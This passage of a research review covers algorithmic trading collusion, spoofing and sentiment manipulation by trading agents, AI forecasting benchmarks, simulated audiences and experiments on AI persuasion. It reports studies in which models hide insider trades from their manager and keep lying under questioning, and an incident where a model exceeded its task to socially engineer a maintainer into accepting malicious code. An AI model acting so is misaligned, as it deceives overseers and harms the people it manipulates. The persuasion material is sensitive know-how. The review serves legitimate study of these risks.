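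new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation].

Here α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. If α = 0.1, ρ = 0.95, the old estimate is 50, the profit is 8 and the best next estimate is 60, then the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (8 + 57) = 51.5. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random, and it does this less often as training goes on.

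The program models the market only by recording what has made money. Its table contains no information about rivals or their beliefs.

### Cartel profits without an agreement

The programs had no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate, but they learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues found that this happened in two ways, depending on how much the price revealed.

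The first route needs little noise and many investors who ignore news about the asset. The last price is then a fairly good sign of whether all the programs held back. As the programs experiment less, they all trade aggressively against each other, which lowers their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. Through occasional random trials, they learn that holding back earns more after a calm price, while aggressive trading still earns the most after a sharp move. If one program then trades aggressively while the others hold back, it moves the price and sets off a round of aggressive trading. This works as a punishment, although no program planned it.

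The other route depends on a mistake in learning. If a program places a large order just as the noise traders happen to trade in the same direction, the price moves against it and it loses heavily. It then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps repeating an order that it has overrated until the estimate falls. Over time the programs abandon large orders, and each profits because the others trade in smaller amounts. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

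Tran and Yu tested whether traders punished a rival for deviating from cartel-like trading. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, yet the rival did not react, and deviating gained the trader extra profit equal to 23% of a competitive period's profit. This fits the learning-mistake explanation. It does not refute the punishment explanation, because Dou and colleagues expect punishment only where many investors ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

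More capable systems do not necessarily collude more. In the same test, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training in trading, traded almost exactly at the competitive level. Several weaker language models ended up near the cartel's level, mostly by following rules of thumb that ignored market conditions. Real punishment does appear when programs set shop prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that punishment made undercutting unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Communication may increase collusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites simulated auctions in which language models acting as sellers became more inclined to collude when they could talk to each other directly.

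Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and the law also looks for agreements. But other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, more collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. The table above shows why accuracy falls: prices reflect two-thirds of the good news when the traders compete, but only half when they hold back.

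The programs in these simulations distorted prices and left anyone who relied on those prices worse informed, but they did not deceive other traders or gain by making them believe something false. They sent no false signals and kept information out of the price only by trading less on it, which even an ordinary competitive trader does to some extent.

### Programs that mislead other traders

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders see demand or supply that does not exist. The United States banned the practice in 2010. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program trained only to maximise profit discovered spoofing, as long as it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model that generates orders learned both to spoof and to make the spoofing look like legitimate market making. *Can Reinforcement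 Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) notes that even fairly simple trading rules can sway short-term prices and provoke predictable reactions, so a program searching for profitable strategies could find ones that manipulate the market.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading program a language model to write with. At each step, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative to sound about the company. A small Llama model then wrote a social media post with the chosen tone, in the voice of an opinionated analyst. A second trader in the simulation read the posts, judged their tone and traded accordingly. The first program's only reward was the change in the value of its holdings, and it learned to raise its profit by slanting the posts.

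The deception came from connecting the system's language model to its trading program and rewarding profit. Neither part planned it, since the language model wrote in whatever tone it received and the trading program did not represent language or belief. The system deceived the other trader under the definition that requires no intent, but probably not under the stricter one, which requires a deliberate attempt to cause a false belief. It meets the first definition because it systematically produced false expectations and profited from them.

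The target was also very easy to mislead, because it was a program that Byrd had built to trade on the mood of posts. His result shows that a search for profit can produce misleading messages, but not that investors would fall for them. Testing whether AI can influence people's investment choices requires experiments with people.

Skill at predicting a market and skill at misleading its traders may not go together, either. When Byrd tested the trading program without posts, it made money on average on all nine securities in the periods it had trained on, but lost money on average on five of them later on the same days. A program that forecast prices poorly could still learn to influence a trader who moved them.

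### The insider-trading experiment

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known financial experiment on deception. GPT-4 played an investment manager at an invented company that badly needed better results. It received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, traded on it, and hid this misconduct by leaving the tip out of its report to its manager, although nothing in its instructions told it to lie.

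The manager was a character in the simulation, so no real person was deceived, but the same report would have misled a real manager. It is less clear whether GPT-4 meant to mislead anyone. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) compares GPT-4 with a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and a second coin to decide whether to admit it. The machine will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without having any aim. He also argues that the experimenters had supplied the role, the pressure and the goal, so GPT-4 may just have continued the story.

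Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. He asked each whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, and read off the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

preference for concealment = P(conceal) / [P(conceal) + P(admit)].

He then varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. The models' preference for concealing it was higher when the manager didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is better evidence of deception than a false report alone, because a model that concealed the tip merely out of habit would do so regardless of what the manager knew. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he phrased the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he phrased it negatively.

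The models also had a much stronger preference for concealment when the instructions explained how to do it. Telling them to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive. Shkolnikov concludes that his tests cannot show where a deceptive strategy came from, since a model may have learned it from its training text.

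Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the scenario on seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They varied the instructions and the pressure, and compared a single model with a team of three that divided up the work. Another language model judged the results. Multiplying the rates at each step gives the share of all runs in which the model made the trade, hid the reason and kept hiding it under direct questioning:

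| | Made the trade | Hid the reason, if it traded | Kept hiding it, if it had hidden it | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 35.4% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| Team of three | 68.2% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived their manager twice as often as single models did, almost entirely because they made the forbidden trade more often. After making the trade, a single model was nearly as likely as a team to hide it.

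Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. Among teams, the share of runs with sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%, then to 15% after a second stage in which a small honest model guided each model's own answers. The models kept nearly all of their measured problem-solving ability, with none losing more than 3.2 points across tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. But all seven were well behind the leading closed models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

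Models in trading jobs do not always lie. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a firm in which two traders reported their positions to a manager, with Llama 3.3 70B playing every role. When the manager used these reports to divide up the firm's capital, the traders misreported their positions in only 4 of 1,200 decisions. When a false report could gain them nothing, they misreported 23 times. Many of the false reports may therefore have been mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B was also among the seven models that Onyame and colleagues tested. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' traders had no illegal tip to hide.

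## Forecasting events and predicting people

Unlike a trading program that learns a single market by trial and error, language models can forecast almost anything that a question can describe, from car deliveries to the Pope's travel plans. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Influencing people requires predicting what someone will think or do after reading a particular message. This is a narrower kind of forecasting, and a system that forecasts events well isn't necessarily good at it.

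### How a language model forecasts an event

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament for AI systems ("bots"). One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The simplest bots were general-purpose models that all worked from the same instructions. Each model received a summary of articles gathered by a news service, along with the date, some background and the exact rules for settling the question. It had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and then end with a probability. The instructions also included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

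Starting from "nothing changes" is a crude way of using a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose 2 of 20 comparable companies filed within ten weeks. The forecast then starts near 10% and rises if there is news that points to an earlier filing, such as a report that the company has hired banks.

The best systems put more work into each step. Cassi AI's system, which led the rankings in July 2026, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Much of the advantage over people seems to come from how much these systems can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model does in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with the forecasting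 company Preseen, whose agent read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

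Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.8 will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who rounds up to certainty scores 0 four times in five and 1 one time in five, which averages 0.20.

The same formula explains why systems combine several estimates. Suppose two models forecast 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but their average forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625. The gain of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts, so combining helps only when forecasts differ. Adding many poor forecasters can still make the result worse, because they can raise the average error by more than their variety reduces it. In the Metaculus tournament, which combined yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, teams of two to ten top bots did somewhat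 better than the best bot alone, while teams of 30 or more did worse than the smaller teams.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its questions are about future events, so models cannot have had access to the answers. Several papers claiming that AI has beaten superforecasters tested models on questions that had already been settled, a weakness that *AI forecasting in 2026* points out.

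The gap between AI and the best human forecasters closed quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, found that leading models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but still did significantly worse than superforecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* showed the best model, GPT-4.5, still behind superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on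 questions from prediction markets, which often need judgment about one-off events.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human side of this comparison dates from 2024. The superforecasters and the new models answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The human sample is also small on the questions that matter most. According to *The copier line*, it contains 57 settled market questions and 521 generated from databases, although each group counts for half of the overall score. Good Judgment has an obvious stake in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the main point and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

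A forecaster can get a good Brier score on a market question by repeating the market's price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from June, estimated that models added almost no information beyond the price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added a good deal. The superforecaster estimate comes from only one round, so the comparison is unreliable, and the analysis was published before the July result.

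Metaculus has ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, so the comparison doesn't rely on a frozen human sample. The bots have no access to the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of top bots against the team of Pros. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

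| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side could have a modest lead. Individual Pros have stayed ahead of the bots a little longer than the team has. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

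So rough parity is a fair description for ordinary questions about events, but not for every kind of question. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives this as an example of how badly they underestimate AI progress.

AI's weakness at "what if" questions matters more for persuasion. A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely B is if A happens. A causal forecast, of whether A would bring about B, is harder because A and B may share a cause. For example, a recession might lead voters to throw out a government and then continue under the next one. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in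 November 2026 thought it had improved but still trailed top superforecasters. Anyone choosing what to say to a voter needs a causal forecast of how a message would change what that voter believes.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments with people measure that difference directly, so they make a good test. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They described an imaginary American to GPT-4, showed it the text real participants had read, and asked how this person would answer the survey. They repeated this for many imaginary people, using the treatment text for some and the control text for others. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups'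 average answers.

GPT-4's predictions correlated with the experiments' real effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results.

A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the real effects and still be wrong about their size. If three messages move people by 2, 4 and 6 points and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effect sizes, which would mislead someone deciding whether a campaign is worth paying for, but not someone who only wants to know which message is best.

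Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on nine megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many treatments aimed at the same outcome, such as getting people to exercise or be vaccinated. GPT-4 ranked these treatments less accurately, although this is the kind of ranking a campaign would need most. It is easier to tell a strong experiment from a weak one across all of social science than to tell apart twenty messages that all promote vaccination. The model could still be useful for harm, because the researchers found that it could help identify which anti-vaccination posts would most reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated.

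### Predicting one person's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts individual decisions. Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical task, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. Centaur reads the instructions and everything the person has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

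The researchers kept some participants out of the training data. In almost every experiment, Centaur gave higher probabilities to these people's choices than did specialised models that psychologists had built for the task. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

Critics accept much of this predictive record but doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people can recall about seven. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions of some tasks with an order to always choose the letter J. A participant who understood the order would have chosen J, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have learned patterns in the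 answers that don't depend on the instructions.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) presents the most damaging criticism of Centaur for anyone hoping to simulate an audience. Centaur predicts well when it is given a real person's previous choices before each new one, but that is a much easier task than simulating the person. When it had to produce a whole sequence based on its own earlier choices, its behaviour drifted away from that of people.

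### Simulated audiences

A simulated audience is a set of model-generated characters who answer questions in place of real people. In the most careful version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) went far beyond age and party by interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire, as that person would. Its answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. The study's headline accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

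Part of that accuracy comes from predicting the most common answer. If 80% of Americans agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone is right 80% of the time without distinguishing one person from another. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict the differences between people. They built simulated versions of real people from each person's answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the simulated and real answers in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation across people averaged only about 0.2, so someone relying on these "twins" would know only a little more about an individual than a population average would tell them.

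The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had found the same in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, in which ChatGPT answered an American election survey as if it were the respondents. Its average ratings of social and political groups were close to the real averages, but individual ratings varied too little around them. The answers also changed with small differences in wording and between versions of the model.

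A simulated audience with too little variety hides how differently people respond to a message, which a persuader would want to know. If a message moves half its readers 20 points towards a policy and the other half 10 points away, the average effect is +5. Near-identical simulated readers might all move by 5, which gets the average right but hides that the sender should avoid sending the message to half the audience. Adding more simulated people doesn't help, for the same reason that combining identical forecasts doesn't.

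### Working out what a person has not said

A model can also infer personal facts about someone from their casual comments. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each user's location, age and income. For instance, a commenter who complains about waiting to make a hook turn probably drives in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is a local peculiarity. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do it. Human readers supplied the reference answers, so the test covers only facts that a diligent stranger could work out.

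*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes finding out what a person knows and wants, in order to change their mind, from the usual tests of theory of mind, which only ask an observer to predict what a character in a story will do. A test-taker can pass those tests with a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them", but planning how to change someone's mind requires understanding how beliefs lead to actions.

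In the paper's experiments, a persuader tried to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. The persuader was either told what the target knew and cared about or had to find out. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, language models did well if they were given this information and badly if they had to ask for it. Human persuaders coped in both cases. But when the targets were human, the models were more persuasive than human persuaders in both cases, evidently by some means other than working out each target's beliefs and goals.

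That result weakens the case that theory of mind is the skill that useful and manipulative systems share, because a model can be poor at reading people and still be good at persuading them. But models' weakness at reading people may be temporary. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models give another character a particular belief by moving objects and directing people around, without talking to that character. Over 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its performance suffered more than theirs when the context changed.

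Models sometimes try to influence people without being asked. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident in the institute's own testing that summer. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and used social engineering to try to get the volunteer running an open-source project to accept malicious code. It had to guess what this stranger would find convincing, though the incident alone isn't enough to judge how good the guess was.

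### Choosing a message by its predicted effect

A sender could combine these abilities by using models to write many messages and predict how people will react to each, then sending the one with the best predicted reaction. This is the same search method used to design molecules, except that the score is a forecast of people's reactions.

How much this gains depends on three things: how much the messages really differ in effect, how well the predictions track those differences, and how many messages there are to choose from. If both the real and the predicted effects follow bell curves, then

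expected gain over a random message = r × σ × m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the real effects, r is the correlation between predicted and real effects, and m is how far above average the best of n draws tends to be, in standard deviations (1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000). Suppose that messages for a cause differ with an SD of 1 percentage point, and that r is 0.4. Choosing from 10 messages gains about 0.6 points, from 100 about 1 point, and from 1,000 only 1.3. Perfect predictions would gain 2.5 points from the same hundred messages. Writing ever more messages therefore soon stops paying, while better prediction pays in proportion.

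An experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure in conversations with real people. At each turn, the system wrote a dozen or more possible replies, and a second model predicted which would be most persuasive. The participant saw only that reply. The second model had been trained on earlier conversations in which researchers measured how far people's opinions moved. With open-weight Llama models, selecting replies this way raised the average shift in opinion by about 2.3 percentage points over the same models without selection.

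The predictor in that experiment had learned from tens of thousands of real conversations with known outcomes, whereas GPT-4 had to guess at reactions from general knowledge in the study by Hewitt and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a sender could achieve with simulated people alone. A sender without such conversation data would have to run experiments first or accept weaker predictions and a smaller r.

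A gain in persuasion does not show that an AI system understood individuals, because a reply can score well by persuading almost anybody. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested whether political ads on two issues persuade more when they are matched to the viewer. They first tried the ads on one sample of Americans, used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person, and then showed new participants the ads chosen for them. The chosen ads moved opinion at least 70% more on average than ads picked in other ways, but the advantage appeared mainly on one issue. Matching ads to more than one characteristic of the viewer, such as party and age together, produced no detectable further gain.

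## How far conversations with AI change opinions and actions

The experiments with three policy proposals showed that a language model can persuade people without working out what they believe, so its skill at predicting people is a poor measure of how much it can influence them. Experiments up to early 2025 that measured this influence directly found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. Larger experiments since then have found AI clearly more persuasive than humans in text conversations, though all of them used paid participants.

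### Early comparisons with human persuaders

For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel searched for every experiment up to May 2025 that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. Of the 112 records they screened, seven studies met their criteria. These had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 comparisons. The pooled difference was g = 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Since g is measured in standard deviations, AI's lead would be half a point on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

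The 12 results behind that average vary widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Neither the model, the topic nor the format (a conversation or a one-off message) explained these differences on its own. An equation combining all three accounted for most of the variation, and in it the results were much higher for conversations than for one-off messages. But Hölbling and colleagues warn that the equation may fit the results by chance, because it has six adjustable numbers for only 12 results.

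The models were also old. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and humans were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was somewhat worse at changing intentions. The meta-analysis came out in 2023, too early to cover many modern language models.

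### A quiz with true and false advice

Hölbling and colleagues' seven studies include a quiz experiment in which half of the persuasion was deliberately false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some worked alone, and the others chatted during the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant, who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

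People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The others did better or worse depending on the advice they received:

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it argued for a falsehood, by 15 percentage points compared with 8. False advice had more room to make a difference than true advice, because people who would have got 70% right on their own had 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that Claude had a special talent for lying.

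On the first quiz question, people gave the answer Claude argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they gave the answer a human persuader argued for, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of its false answers, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This gap could arise just because well-informed people are both more likely to catch a falsehood and harder to persuade, but there was almost no such gap with human persuaders. People seem to learn to distrust an AI that misleads them if they know enough to notice.

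The result also depends on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people complied 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% compared with 28.2%). The human figures came from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

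### Voters in three countries

Voters often care far more about their choices than quiz takers care about their answers. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates before a national election. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, more than 2,000 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, followed by about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their elections in 2025.

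Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to an AI arguing for one candidate with people who talked to an AI arguing for the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures are for versions of the AI that were allowed to use facts and evidence.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in share intending to vote for them (points) | 95% confidence interval |
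|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures add together the effects of two opposing AIs, so a campaign would gain less if its rival had no chatbot. Support rose by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre from before the conversation to after it.

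The researchers also had people rate their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reported that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The largest shift came in a smaller experiment, with 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before they had any view on psychedelics, which would explain the difference, but the experiments did not test this.

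In the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a reviewer objected that a committed supporter can move from 100 to 98 without any meaningful change in support. The voting figures partly address this objection, because participants had to say whom they would vote for.

### Conversations against campaign advertisements

David Rand, a senior researcher on the voter study, told *Scientific American* that the effect in the United States was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The advertisement figures came from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) therefore compared AI conversations and campaign advertisements in one experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two rounds.

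In the August 2025 round, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others chatted with an AI that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI conversations raised it by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they can't be compared directly with the average shifts on a 100-point scale that Lin and colleagues reported.

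Chen and colleagues tested an advertisement directly only on immigration. They also meant to show one against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault displayed a blank page. They substituted a result from one of their earlier studies, in which such an advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. Reweighting that result to match the new participants lowered it to 5.9 points. The AI conversations on the minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, more than either figure.

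The conversations also lasted longer than the advertisements. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take several minutes to read, and the participant had to reply. Several minutes of good advertising might have closed some of the gap. Campaigns would still find it useful to know that a conversation persuades people more than the advertisements they normally buy, but they can show advertisements to people who never agreed to a conversation.

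In the second round, in November 2025, newer models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest pooled effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. Their evidence is thin because they did not vary ability while holding everything else constant. They report that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on a broad expert-level test on which OpenAI's o3 had scored 24.9% a few months earlier, yet Grok 4 persuaded people least in both rounds. An earlier study by the same research group found an older Claude model no better than human campaigning, so something improved between the two studies, but it may not have been general ability.

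### AI against debaters and canvassers

Advertisements are a weak benchmark for AI persuasion because they cannot reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with the best human persuaders they could find, and gave those persuaders money, time and practice. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

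Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The typed conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
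| Ordinary online participants | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, 8 hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
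| AI | 6 models | Written instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The tournament winners had come through four elimination rounds that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. None of the 318 estimates for individual debaters, tournament winners and ordinary participants exceeded the AI average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

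Coaching helped the debaters less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. At any point in an old transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, and the confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. They had trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the first experiment and trailed it by 4.1 in the second. (Both gaps are larger than the table suggests because AI did slightly better in these two experiments than in the third.)

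Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers instructed one version of the AI to write about as much as the debaters did and delayed its replies to match theirs, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

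That tie may also help explain why Hölbling and colleagues found no difference between AI and humans. Seven of their 12 comparisons used a single written message, which was under 200 words in five of them. This format removes most of the advantage of writing a lot quickly. If a model's lead over experts disappears when it has to type like a person, the lead comes largely from speed and volume and is weak evidence that the model understands people better.

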